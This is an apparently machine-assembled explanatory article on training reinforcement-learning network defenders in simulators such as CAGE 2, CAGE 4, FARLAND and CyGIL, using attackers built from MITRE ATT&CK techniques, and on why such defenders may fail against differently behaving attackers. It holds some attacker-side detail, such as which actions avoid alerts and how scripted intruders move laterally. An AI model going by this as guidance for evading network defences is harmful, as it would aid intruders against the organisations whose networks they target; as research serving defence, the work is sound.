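# Training network defenders on MITRE ATT&amp;CK attacker behaviour, and how they fail when the attacker behaves differently

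## How a network defender is trained by reinforcement learning

In autonomous network defence, software decides on its own how to respond to an intrusion in a computer network, including which machines to inspect, clean, or wipe and rebuild. Human analysts traditionally make these decisions by working through queues of alerts, with some help from playbooks that automate fixed responses. Much recent research instead trains a defender by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

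A defender that learns by trial and error needs an attacker to practise against. Researchers simulate one, usually basing its behaviour on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders have done in real networks. They conventionally call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. Green or gray agents simulate the network's ordinary users, whose legitimate activity the defender has to tell apart from an attack.

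### One episode of CAGE 2

CAGE 2 is a public competition in network defence that many later papers build on. A working group of TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, opened it in April 2022. The competition runs on CybORG, a simulator in which an attacker and a defender act on a modelled network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the organisers Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), describes a small factory network with three subnets. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists its 13 hosts: five user machines in the first subnet, three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine in the second, and an operational server and three operational hosts in the third. The attacker aims to reach the operational server, which the factory depends on, and disrupt its services.

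An episode is one run of the game, after which the network resets. In CAGE 2 it lasts 30, 50 or 100 turns. The attacker begins with administrator ("root") access to one user machine, and the rules do not let the defender evict it from there. To take over another machine, the attacker must find the hosts on a subnet, find out which services a host runs, exploit a vulnerable service, and then gain administrator access. Once it has that access on the operational server, it can start the disruption.

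Each turn the defender receives an observation, which is all it knows about the network. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the observation in the first CAGE challenge, which used the same network structure, as 52 bits, four for each host. The four bits record whether the host shows signs of a scan or an exploit and what access the attacker has there (none, user, administrator or unknown). *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) points out that the observation can be wrong, because the simulated users set off false alarms and some real intrusions raise no alert.

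The defender then picks an action. *Monitor* scans the whole network for malicious activity, and *Analyse* looks closely at one host. *Remove* kills the attacker's processes on a host, but fails if the attacker already has administrator access. *Restore* returns a host to a known good state and works at any level of access. The defender can also place one of eight kinds of decoy, which are fake services that waste the attacker's effort. Not every kind works on every host. According to the table in Emerson and colleagues, the operational server accepts four kinds and one of the enterprise servers accepts only one. *Analyse*, *Remove*, *Restore* and the eight decoys each need a target, so with 13 hosts, plus *Monitor* and the option of doing nothing, the defender chooses among 145 actions every turn.

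Suppose an alert suggests that the attacker has just exploited a user machine. The defender may have only one turn to use *Remove*, which carries a smaller penalty than *Restore*, because escalation never fails in CAGE 2 once an exploit has succeeded, and *Remove* cannot evict an attacker that has escalated. If the defender spends that turn on *Analyse* to check whether the alert is real, it may find an intruder that only *Restore* can evict. If it restores the machine on every alert, it also incurs the penalty on false alerts.

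The policy is the rule the defender uses to make these choices. In most of this research, it is a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each available action. The network learns the rule through training, which adjusts its parameters so that its choices earn more reward.

### What the scores mean

The reward in CAGE 2 is never positive. Kiely and colleagues give it, for each turn, as

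$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,i$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has administrator access, $s$ is the number of servers on which it has such access, $r$ is 1 if the defender used *Restore* that turn, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The subtraction of 1 from $h$ excuses the foothold that the defender cannot remove. An episode's score is the sum over its turns, and the best possible score is 0: the attacker gains administrator access nowhere new and the defender never restores anything.

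The defender loses 1 point once for restoring a server, but leaving the attacker on it loses 1 point every turn and may lead to disruption, which loses 10 points a turn. Restoring a user machine also loses 1 point, the same as leaving the attacker there for ten turns, so waiting loses fewer points in the short run. In the long run, however, the attacker can use that machine to reach the servers.

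CAGE 2 tested entrants against three scripts, two of which attack the network. BLine starts with a map of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and it tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. The third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves the network alone when there is no attack. The averages below, from Wolk and colleagues, are for 100-turn episodes.

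| Defender | Score against BLine | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1134.0 | −972.4 |
| Acts at random | −726.9 | −566.4 |
| Hand-written rule using only *Restore* | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Organisers' baseline, reinforcement learning | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Wolk and colleagues' best ensemble of learned policies | −11.5 | −19.5 |

A score of about −20 over 100 turns is −0.2 a turn, which is what the defender loses if the attacker holds two extra user machines for the whole episode, every server stays safe and nothing is restored. A score of about −190 is −1.9 a turn, equivalent to the attacker holding nearly two servers throughout. The hand-written rule keeps restoring machines, but the attacker keeps returning. Those restorations can lose it at most 100 points, one per turn, so at least 92 of the points it lost to Meander came from what the attacker held or disrupted.

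Competition totals are on a different scale because they add up the results for all the attackers and all three episode lengths. The CardiffUni team won with −54.57, and Wolk and colleagues came second with −57.14.

Small score differences between good defenders may not be reliable. Emerson and colleagues found bugs in the original CAGE 2 code: only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, the observation often missed intrusions on some hosts, and one decoy had another decoy's label. These bugs could easily move a score by a point or two, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between −20 and −190.

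Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that saw the attacker's true position, with no false or missing alerts, and knew which attacker it faced. Against BLine it scored −14.9, worse than the ensemble, which had to work from noisy alerts. The gap may be partly due to tuning, since the privileged defender used mostly default settings. They attribute it to BLine's fixed path, which lets a defender anticipate the next move and rely less on alerts. If they are right, a good score partly reflects knowledge of the particular opponent.

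### How the policy improves

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count a little less. Most CAGE 2 entrants used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which plays a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates whether each action earned more or less than the policy usually earns from that situation, and makes the better actions more probable. To keep one lucky or unlucky batch from wrecking the policy, PPO gives no further credit for moving an action's probability beyond a set margin, which is 20% in the experiments of Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*.

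The expectation in $J$ averages over everything that varies between training episodes: false alarms, actions that fail by chance, and the attacker. Foley and colleagues trained each of their specialist defenders in 100-turn episodes against a single attacker script until the reward stopped rising. Wolk and colleagues drew BLine or Meander at random at the start of each episode, so that the defender would not overfit to either. In both cases, an attacker that never appears in training contributes nothing to $J$, so PPO does not optimise the defender's performance against it.

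### The catalogue behind the attackers

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri, 2023) traces ATT&CK to a 2013 experiment at Fort Meade, in which researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, played attackers and defenders on a network to improve the detection of intruders by their behaviour. MITRE still maintains the catalogue and revises it about twice a year.

ATT&CK's entries have three levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as Lateral Movement, which covers entering and controlling further machines on a network. A technique is a general way to reach that goal. In T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services, for example, the intruder uses a programming error in a service on another machine to run code there. A procedure is a specific implementation of a technique. MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* (2018) lists two dozen procedure examples,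 including the WannaCry ransomware, which spread by exploiting a flaw in version 1 of SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol.

Each example cites public reports. For WannaCry, these are two technical analyses of the malware and an alert from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team. The entry for NotPetya, a similar piece of malware, also cites a US criminal case. The catalogue therefore holds behaviour that someone has caught, analysed and published, and intruders can use a method for some time before it has an entry. It grows as more behaviour comes to light. Al-Sada and colleagues counted 191 techniques and 385 sub-techniques for enterprise networks in version 11, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, released in October 2026.

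### Why training happens in simulators

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attacks, and nobody can run those on a network that an organisation depends on. Emulation is the more realistic substitute. Virtual hosts run real operating systems and applications, and the attacker executes real commands. A simulator keeps a record of the network's state and applies rules for how each action changes it, without running any of that software.

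Emulation is slow. In FARLAND, a framework that MITRE and the US National Security Agency built for training network defenders, emulated games on a 10-node network averaged 10 minutes, and games with 100 nodes or more could take over two hours (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021). One training run in the paper covered roughly 120,000 games, which would take more than two years if played one after another at 10 minutes each. Running games in parallel on several machines is faster but costs more.

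FARLAND's simulated episodes take between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, and later simulators are much faster. Emerson and colleagues wrote a stripped-down CAGE 2 that is up to about 950 times as fast as the original when running many episodes in parallel. The reduced version of the simulator in *NetForge RL* (2026) reaches 250,000 turns a second on ordinary processors.

Simulation is faster but less realistic, because the designer has to specify every consequence in advance. Molina-Markham and colleagues give the example of lateral movement. In emulation, the attacker's program either compromises the next host or fails, and the logs record what happened. In simulation, somebody must write down what packets and log entries the move creates and how it changes the target. The defender cannot see or do anything the designer leaves out. For instance, the CAGE 2 defender could not patch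 a vulnerable machine or cut it off from the network until *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) added those actions. FARLAND therefore offers both modes. Researchers can train in simulation, then use emulation to calibrate the simulator's probabilities and check the resulting policies.

### Other training environments

CAGE 4, released in 2024, also runs on CybORG but is much larger. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes five defenders that share a network divided into security zones, each with 3 to 10 user machines and 1 to 6 servers. These numbers are redrawn for every 500-turn episode. Simulated users work on every host, and the defenders lose points when those users cannot work, so a defender that shuts everything down scores badly.

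FARLAND differs from the CAGE challenges in its attackers. Some use ATT&CK techniques to pursue an ordinary goal, such as stealing a file, while others try to mislead the learning defender. FARLAND's gray agents produce background traffic, which keeps the defender from reacting to any activity it sees.

Cyberwheel, a training environment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ties each of the attacker's actions to an ATT&CK technique (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*). The resulting alerts pass through simulated detectors that can drop some, distort others and add false ones. The paper's example defender works mainly by placing decoy hosts.

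All four environments can produce a defender with a good score, but that score is an average over episodes against the attackers their designers supplied. An intruder on a real network may use techniques the simulated attacker lacked, use the same techniques in a different order, or behave like an ordinary user for long stretches. Molina-Markham and colleagues already listed the defender's sensitivity to such deviations as an open question when they introduced FARLAND. It is therefore unclear how well a defender that does well against an attacker built from the catalogue would perform against a different one.

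## How catalogued techniques become a simulated attacker

ATT&CK entries are written in prose for security analysts, so a simulator cannot run them directly. To turn them into an attacker, a designer first chooses which techniques the attacker will have. The designer then gives each technique preconditions (what must be true before the attacker can use it), effects (what changes if it works), a probability of success and a probability of setting off an alert. The designer also defines the traces that the defender sees, and finally writes a rule for choosing the attacker's next action.

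Together these choices fix how likely each possible attack is during training. Let $a_t$ be the attacker's action at turn $t$, $d_t$ the defender's action, $h_t$ everything the attacker has observed so far, $s_t$ the state of the network and $o_t$ what the defender observes. For a given sequence of defender actions, and ignoring chance in what the attacker itself observes, the probability that an attack unfolds in one particular way is

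$$P(\text{attack}) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, d_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The first factor is the ordering rule. The second covers preconditions, effects and success, and the third covers alerts and other traces. ATT&CK provides names for the possible values of $a_t$ and some prose relevant to the second and third factors, but the designer has to supply all the numbers.

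### One technique, many procedures

T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services, shows how much a designer has to decide. The 24 procedure examples in MITRE's entry rely on different programming errors. More than half involve SMB, the file-sharing protocol that WannaCry attacked. Six involve Zerologon, a flaw in Windows' Netlogon service that several groups used against domain controllers, which manage a network's accounts. Stuxnet and Flame used a flaw in the print spooler.

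In CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, the attacker has a single action for escalating privileges. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) lists the five attacking actions of CAGE 2 with their ATT&CK labels: discovering other machines (T1018), discovering the services on a machine (T1046), exploiting a service (T1210), escalating privileges (TA0004) and stopping a service (T1489). TA0004 is the label of a whole tactic, so the escalation action stands in for every way an intruder might gain administrator access.

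Merging procedures does harm because they don't all behave alike. An intruder who takes over a domain controller through Zerologon can affect every account on the network, while one who exploits a print spooler has gained a foothold on one machine. These intrusions call for different responses, but a defender trained only on the merged action has no chance to learn the difference.

### Preconditions and effects

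MITRE's entry for T1210 describes the technique's preconditions loosely. An intruder "may need to determine if the remote system is in a vulnerable state", for instance by scanning for services or missing patches. The effect is that the intruder's code runs on the target with the exploited service's permissions.

To exploit a machine in CAGE 2, the attacker only needs to have discovered it and its services. A successful exploit usually gives the attacker ordinary user access, though Kiely and colleagues note a small chance of getting administrator access straight away. An attacker with only user access then escalates, which always works unless the defender evicts it first. On a real network, exploiting a highly privileged service might make escalation unnecessary, and a well-configured machine might make escalation very hard. CAGE 2 represents both cases with the same two steps, exploit and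 then escalate.

Whether an attack is possible at all can depend on how finely a designer describes the preconditions. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) converts 16 ATT&CK techniques into formal actions for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The source material was Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that each carry out one technique on a real machine. A language model proposed the preconditions and effects, and a person checked them against the test files and the results of running the tests. The reported correction rate was 11.0%.

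One of the techniques was T1021.002, in which an intruder uses stolen credentials to reach another Windows machine through its administrative file shares. The obvious precondition is that the intruder has administrator rights on the target. Varunsegar found that the same command with the same credentials failed at first, then succeeded after a change to only one Windows registry setting, which limits what local administrators can do over a network. A planner given only the obvious precondition would therefore produce a plan that passes every formal check but fails on the machine.

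The corpus is small, and this was the only technique of the 16 where Varunsegar found that a finer vocabulary captured a real distinction. Two others, injecting code into a running process and reading credentials from memory, were hard to formalise. Still, only the vocabulary changed between the two runs of the registry test, so the test isolates its effect. It also suggests that a simulator can easily let an attacker through where a real one would be stopped, while leaving the setting that would have stopped it out of the defender's options.

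### Success, time and detection

The CAGE 2 attacker takes one action per turn. In CAGE 4, each action has a duration, and TTCP publishes these durations along with the chances that an action triggers an alert or fails.

| Attacker's action | ATT&CK label | Turns | Chance of an alert | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find machines on a subnet | T1018 | 1 | None | None |
| Scan a machine's services, fast | T1046 | 1 | 75% | None |
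| Scan a machine's services, slowly | T1046 | 3 | 25% | None |
| Exploit a service | T1210 | 4 | None | "Medium", depending on the exploit |
| Escalate privileges | TA0004 | 2 | None | None |
| Stop a service | T1489 | 2 | None | None |
| Check for decoys | No label | 2 | None | Misses half of decoys; 10% false positives |

TTCP's figures are round numbers that make for a reasonable game. They do not come from ATT&CK, which has no such measurements. A fast scan saves two turns and triples the chance of an alert. The two scans share the label T1046, although they look different to a defender. A researcher who reports only that an attacker "uses T1046" has not specified which scan it uses, or how often.

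The table's most surprising entry is T1210. By TTCP's figures, exploiting a service never triggers an alert itself unless the service is a decoy, in which case the exploit fails and the defender gets an alert. A defender trained on these numbers has reason to rely on scans and decoys for its warnings. If a real intruder already had a list of vulnerable machines and skipped the scan, the defender would lose the warnings that scans provide.

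Long pauses are missing too. According to CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview*, which documents the attackers available in CAGE 4, the standard scripted attacker cannot choose to sleep. It waits only while an earlier action is still running. The training distribution therefore excludes intruders who gain access and then do nothing for most of an episode, hoping the defender will stop looking.

### The traces an attack leaves

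For T1210 on Windows, MITRE recommends that analysts look for several events close together in time: a connection to a port used for file sharing or remote access, a crash or unexpected restart of the service behind it, an unusual program started by that service, and signs of further movement afterwards. None of these is strong evidence alone, because services also crash for harmless reasons and administrators routinely connect to machines. On Linux, the signs include core dumps (files saved when a program crashes) and command shells started by a service.

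CAGE 2 compresses all of this into the four bits per machine described in the previous section. The defender never has to connect a crash with a login, because the simulator has in effect already done so, with some error. This makes learning far easier, but on a real network the trained policy depends on other software to produce equally good alerts.

A simulator needs a separate rule for generating false alerts. In CAGE 4, each time an ordinary-user agent works on its own machine or contacts a server, the action has a 1% chance of looking malicious. In a security zone with ten machines whose users act every turn, that produces about one false alert every ten turns. These alerts are random, whereas false alerts on a real network tend to have causes that a defender could learn to recognise, such as a nightly backup or an administrator's script.

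Cyberwheel, the Oak Ridge environment, builds its attacker from Atomic Red Team procedures and labels alerts by technique, so a researcher can trace a defender's mistake to the technique behind it. Although Cyberwheel's simulated detectors drop and distort some alerts, the labels still give the defender information that an analyst often has to work out, such as which technique, if any, caused a service to crash.

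FARLAND also makes the designer specify what the attacker sees. Molina-Markham and colleagues give the attacker its own imperfect record of the network, including which machines it believes it has compromised. In emulation, that record comes from the text and exit codes that real attack programs return, and a security product may terminate a program before it returns anything useful. The attacker can therefore misjudge its position and waste time on a machine it no longer controls.

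### Putting the actions in order

BLine and Meander, the two scripted attackers in CAGE 2, use the same five actions and differ only in the rule that orders them. Each scans, exploits and escalates on the machines it targets. BLine does this only along its direct route to the operational server, whereas Meander must attack four more machines in the user subnet before it moves on.

With so few attacker scripts, a defender can do well by recognising which one it faces. Kiely and colleagues found that the strongest class of CAGE 2 entries was hierarchical, with a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to a defender trained against it. Samaddar and colleagues trained a model to predict the attacker's hidden actions from the defender's observations and last action. They report high accuracy against both scripts, but they trained the model on the attacker's true actions, taken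 from the simulator, and a real network would not provide those.

CAGE 4 uses a less predictable script. The attacker records how far it has got on each machine it has found. Whenever it is free to act, it picks one of these machines at random, then picks an action with probabilities that depend on that machine's record. The CAGE Challenge documentation gives the full set of probabilities.

| Attacker's progress on the machine | Next action, with its probability |
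|---|---|
| Knows the address | Search the subnet 0.5, fast scan 0.25, slow scan 0.25 |
| Knows the address, subnet already searched | Fast scan 0.5, slow scan 0.5 |
| Knows the services | Exploit 0.5, search the subnet 0.25, check for decoys 0.25 |
| Knows the services, subnet already searched | Exploit 0.75, check for decoys 0.25 |
| User access | Escalate 0.5, search the subnet 0.5, withdraw 0 |
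| User access, subnet already searched | Escalate 1, withdraw 0 |
| Administrator access | Search the subnet 0.5, stop a service 0.25, degrade a service 0.25, withdraw 0 |
| Administrator access, subnet already searched | Stop a service 0.5, degrade a service 0.5, withdraw 0 |

Here T1210 becomes a random draw that succeeds with a probability of 0.5 or 0.75. If the exploit works, the attacker's record for the machine changes to user access. If it fails, the record does not change, and the attacker may try again on a later turn. The attacker uses the fast and slow scans equally often, so on average half of its scans raise an alert.

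The attacker reacts to the defender in two small ways. It notices when it has lost access to a machine and corrects its record, and it takes account of decoys it has detected when choosing an exploit. But its probabilities never change, so after ten evictions in a row it is as likely to attack the same machine as before. It has an action for withdrawing from a machine to avoid discovery, but the probability of that action is zero in every row. A defender trained against this script therefore never meets an intruder who retreats when noticed and returns later by another route.

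The script also spreads between subnets in a very regular way. When the attacker gains administrator access to the first server in a subnet, it obtains the addresses of the first servers in connected subnets. The only other way in is through an ordinary user, such as one who opens a phishing email. A defender could therefore learn to watch the first server in each subnet, which works well in CAGE 4 but may be useless elsewhere. Researchers can write variants of the script by editing the probabilities or making the attacker more likely to target servers, but TTCP scored competition entries against the standard version.

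### Planners and generative programs

FARLAND offers two other ways to order the actions. One is a planner, which works out a sequence that reaches a goal such as copying data from a protected server, flooding a messaging system with traffic or creating an unauthorised user account. If an action fails, the planner can in principle look for another sequence from the attack's current state.

The other is a generative program, an ordinary program in which some steps are random choices. Running it once produces a trace, meaning one complete record of what happened. Molina-Markham and colleagues define the program by the set of all its possible traces and their weights,

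$$\{(x, \xi)\}$$

where $x$ is a trace and the weight $\xi$ corresponds to the probability that a run of the program produces it. To take an invented example, suppose that after a scan the attacker tries T1210 with probability 0.7 and otherwise waits, and that the exploit works with probability 0.6. The trace "scan, exploit, success" then has weight 0.42, "scan, exploit, failure" has 0.28 and "scan, wait" has 0.30.

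In 2021 Molina-Markham and colleagues contrasted this approach with CybORG's state machines, which move between a fixed list of states by fixed rules. The CAGE 4 script, released later, is closer to this approach because it also makes random choices and so defines a distribution over traces. A generative program adds memory and arbitrary conditions, so the attacker could become more cautious after each eviction or wait for a busy period. FARLAND's attackers can also concede the game when the defender has contained them.

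The extra freedom does not make an attacker realistic, because someone still has to choose the 0.7 and the 0.6, and a program that runs three techniques in a fixed sequence is as narrow as BLine.

### Building the simulator from real attacks

Designers can avoid guessing some of these numbers by running real attack tools and recording what happens. *SoK* (Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, 2020) reviews 11 open-source tools that imitate intruders, including Atomic Red Team and MITRE's CALDERA. CALDERA controls implants on compromised machines. Each implant reports to a central server, receives a command, runs it and sends back the result.

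CyGIL, from Defence Research and Development Canada, uses CALDERA for its attacker's actions. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) used CyGIL to train an attacker by reinforcement learning on an emulated network of Windows and Linux machines. The attacker starts on one machine after a successful phishing email and tries to reach the domain controller. It loses 1 point for each action and gains 100 for reaching its target, with at most 80 actions in an episode.

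Emulation is too slow for all of the training, so CyGIL generates its own simulator. An untrained attacker first learns in the emulator until its score jumps, which shows that it has found some useful moves. CyGIL turns the recorded actions and results into a state machine, and a new attacker trains in it until it stops improving. Li and colleagues then test that attacker in the emulator. If it does badly, they run it there for a few more episodes (ten, for example), add the new records to the earlier ones and rebuild the simulator. Training takes less than an hour in the simulator, compared with days or weeks in the emulator.

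Such a simulator takes its effects and failure rates from real commands, a clear advance on a table of round numbers. Li and colleagues found that commands often fail even when their parameters are correct, because the target has to meet conditions the attacker cannot see. CyGIL also separates procedures that CybORG would merge. Six of its 16 actions are different ways of carrying out T1021, Remote Services, in which the intruder logs in to another machine with valid credentials.

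The first simulator covers only a small part of the possible states, mostly those on the way to the attacker's goal. A defender that pushed the attacker off that path would lead it into states with no records. The reward has no penalty for being noticed, so training doesn't teach the attacker to avoid detection. The CyGIL attacker also moves between machines with stolen credentials and never by exploiting a flaw in a service (T1210). A defender trained against CyGIL's attacker and one trained in CAGE 2 would both have practised against "lateral movement", but the attacks they faced would have almost nothing in common.

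### How much of ATT&CK the simulators cover

The CAGE 2 attackers use four of the 227 enterprise techniques in version 20 of ATT&CK, or 1.8%. Their actions, including escalation, which has only a tactic label, fall under four of MITRE's 15 tactics: Discovery, Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation and Impact. CyGIL's 16 actions cover ten techniques, or 4.4%, under five tactics. The two share only T1018, so together they cover 13 techniques, or 5.7%. FARLAND has no fixed total because researchers write its attackers, and Cyberwheel's total depends on which Atomic Red Team procedures its users include.

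WannaCry illustrates what is missing better than the percentages do. Al-Sada and colleagues list 16 enterprise techniques for it, under eight tactics. The CAGE 2 attackers have three of them: finding other machines, exploiting their services and stopping services. They cannot encrypt files, which is central to ransomware, hide their files, or disguise their communications with encryption and a proxy. They also do not steal credentials or copy data out of the network, as other intruders do.

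Low coverage partly reflects a simulation's scope. Techniques against cloud services are irrelevant to a simulated factory network with 13 machines, and a defender that can only clean or rebuild machines may not need to know how an intruder got in. High coverage can also hide gaps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government has linked to China, in which high coverage of techniques hid gaps in the coverage of their implementations. That study concerned rules for detecting intruders, but the same problem arises when simulating them. CybORG covers T1210 by the usual way of counting, but it has one generic action in place of 24 documented procedures.

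### The catalogue as a training distribution

The best reason to start from ATT&CK is that real intruders have used the techniques it lists. A designer who invents an attacker from scratch may produce one that exploits quirks of the simulator, and a defender trained against it would learn to guard against those quirks. ATT&CK also gives researchers a common vocabulary. If one defender fails against T1210 and another against T1021, anyone can look up the two techniques.

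Zilberman and colleagues point out that exercises with human attackers are expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. An automated attack can run again with a single parameter changed. Researchers need this to tell whether a defender has improved or merely had an easier opponent.

The catalogue is not a good guide to how often attackers use each technique. The number of procedure examples under a technique is a count of groups and pieces of software, so it is a poor basis for weighting techniques. WannaCry counts once under T1210, however many machines it infected. Two of the other examples, Empire and PoshC2, are attack toolkits, and their entries record that the toolkit contains a suitable exploit but don't describe a particular intrusion. Methods that investigators rarely notice are also likely to have too few examples.

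ATT&CK does not give the order of events either. It lists tactics in a rough sequence from reconnaissance to impact, but intruders skip tactics and return to them. Varunsegar notes that CALDERA and Atomic Red Team inherit this problem because they mainly test techniques one at a time and generally lack the causal logic to link them into a full attack.

The catalogue helps a designer list the possible actions, but it gives very little information about the factor $P(a_t \mid h_t)$ in the formula at the start of this section, which is the probability of each action given what has happened so far. BLine, Meander and the CAGE 4 script differ most in this factor, which comes entirely from their designers. The label "based on ATT&CK" is therefore accurate for such an attacker's actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker chooses among them as an intruder would.

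Molina-Markham and colleagues treat network defence as a spectrum of games that differ in the attacker's methods, the network and the defender's goals, and they sensibly want researchers to vary all three. ATT&CK works well as a list from which to draw many different attackers, but much less well as a justification for using only one.

### New labels and new attacks

A revision of the catalogue can change the labels even when intruders' behaviour stays the same. Version 19, for example, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, for intruders who hide, and Defense Impairment, for those who interfere with the defences. According to *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, by the security vendor D3 Security, Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, with a narrower meaning, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

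The release also merged and renumbered techniques. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users of the company's security software to find rules labelled T1562, the old entry for impairing defences, because MITRE had merged parts of it into T1685. An intruder who switched off a logging service before the release and again after it would run the same commands and leave the same gap in the logs. A new entry need not describe new behaviour either. Version 19 added Social Engineering as a technique, though intruders had long been tricking people.

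Renumbering ATT&CK techniques affects a trained defender only if technique labels are part of its input. A CAGE 2 defender receives bits for scans, exploits and access, so renumbering has no effect on it. If a defender received technique labels with its alerts, a renumbered label could look like an unfamiliar attack. That would be a maintenance fault, and the right fix would be to update the mapping rather than retrain the defender against new attackers.

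Version 20, from October 2026, contains more that may reflect real changes in attacker behaviour. It adds techniques that involve AI and describes new campaigns, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The number of enterprise techniques rose from 222 to 227 between the two versions. This increase does not measure how much attackers changed in those six months, because MITRE can add an entry for an old method or describe a new method under an existing entry.

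T1210 shows the opposite case, in which the attacks change under the same label. MITRE created the entry in April 2018 and later added Zerologon, whose vulnerability number dates from 2020, beside SMB exploits from years earlier. A simulator with a single exploit action would have needed no update, so its defender would have kept training against the same attacker.

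## Why success against one attacker guarantees little about another

The designer of a simulated attacker sets how likely each attack is during training, so a good score shows only that the defender can handle that mixture of attacks. Reinforcement learning theory explains why the score is weak evidence of how the defender would do against any other mixture.

### The attacker as part of the environment

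Researchers usually model the defender's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The defender cannot see the network's state directly, and each turn the state changes with a probability that depends on the current state and the defender's action. A POMDP allows only one decision-maker. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that any other agent has to be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

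Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, make this explicit by treating the attacker's rule as a piece of code $c$ that sits inside the environment. In the previous section's notation, where $a$ is the attacker's action and $d$ the defender's, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$T(s' \mid s, d, c) = \sum_a P(a \mid s, c)\; P(s' \mid s, a, d)$$

provided that $s$ includes whatever the attacker remembers. The sum runs over everything the attacker might do, so the learning algorithm treats a decision by the attacker as one more random event, like an action that fails by chance.

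The expected total reward $J(\pi, c)$ that training maximises therefore depends on both the policy $\pi$ and the attacker's rule $c$. Replacing $c$ with another rule $c'$ changes $T$, so the defender faces a different decision problem with the same hosts, actions and rewards. The best policy for the old problem may perform poorly on the new one.

Even a proof of optimality depends on the attacker it assumes. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) proves that CAGE 2 has an optimal defence and that the paper's search method converges to it. The model draws the attacker's strategy from a probability distribution, so "optimal" means best on average over that distribution, and the proof does not cover attackers outside it.

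Even when two attackers are similar, a defender trained against one may not generalise efficiently to the other. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) proves that environments can have very similar dynamics and rewards, share optimal trajectories and be easy to solve one at a time, yet no algorithm can generalise across them efficiently. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for similar environments that also share an optimal policy and have no randomness in their dynamics, but a network under attack is unlikely to meet those conditions. The impossibility result rests on a worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not show that any particular defender will fail.

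### States that training never visited

In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) estimate that CAGE 2 has around $10^{39}$ possible states. Each of their training runs lasts 4 million turns (400 rounds of 100 episodes, with 100 turns per episode). The defender therefore encounters only a tiny fraction of the states, and the attacker's behaviour largely determines which ones. A defender trained only against BLine, which heads straight for the operational server, will rarely see an intruder controlling every user machine. Its response to that situation hardly affects its reward during training, so training has little chance to correct it.

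Small differences between attackers can add up over an episode. Suppose a new attacker copies the old one, except that each turn it has a 1% chance of making a move the old one never made. Over 100 turns, the probability of at least one such move is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After the first such move, the defender may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the gap between simulated and real rewards into two parts. Response error arises when the world reacts differently in the same state, and state-displacement error arises when the policy ends up in different states. CAGE 2 applies the same reward formula whichever attacker is playing, so a new attacker hurts the defender's performance by leading its policy into different states. The loss depends on how well the defender's neural network extrapolates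 to those states, and there may be no loss if they require the same responses as familiar ones.

### Familiar alerts with a new meaning

A defender can also go wrong on observations it has seen thousands of times. Since it cannot see the state, an ideal defender keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the network is in state $s$ given everything observed so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

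$$b_t(s) = \eta\; P(o_t \mid s, c) \sum_{s'} T(s \mid s', d_{t-1}, c)\; b_{t-1}(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the previous state, $o_t$ is the new observation and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the attacker changes the order of its actions, $T$ changes, and if it switches to a quieter procedure, $P(o_t \mid s, c)$ changes. Most trained defenders don't calculate a belief, but training favours policies that act as if they had the correct belief for the training attacker.

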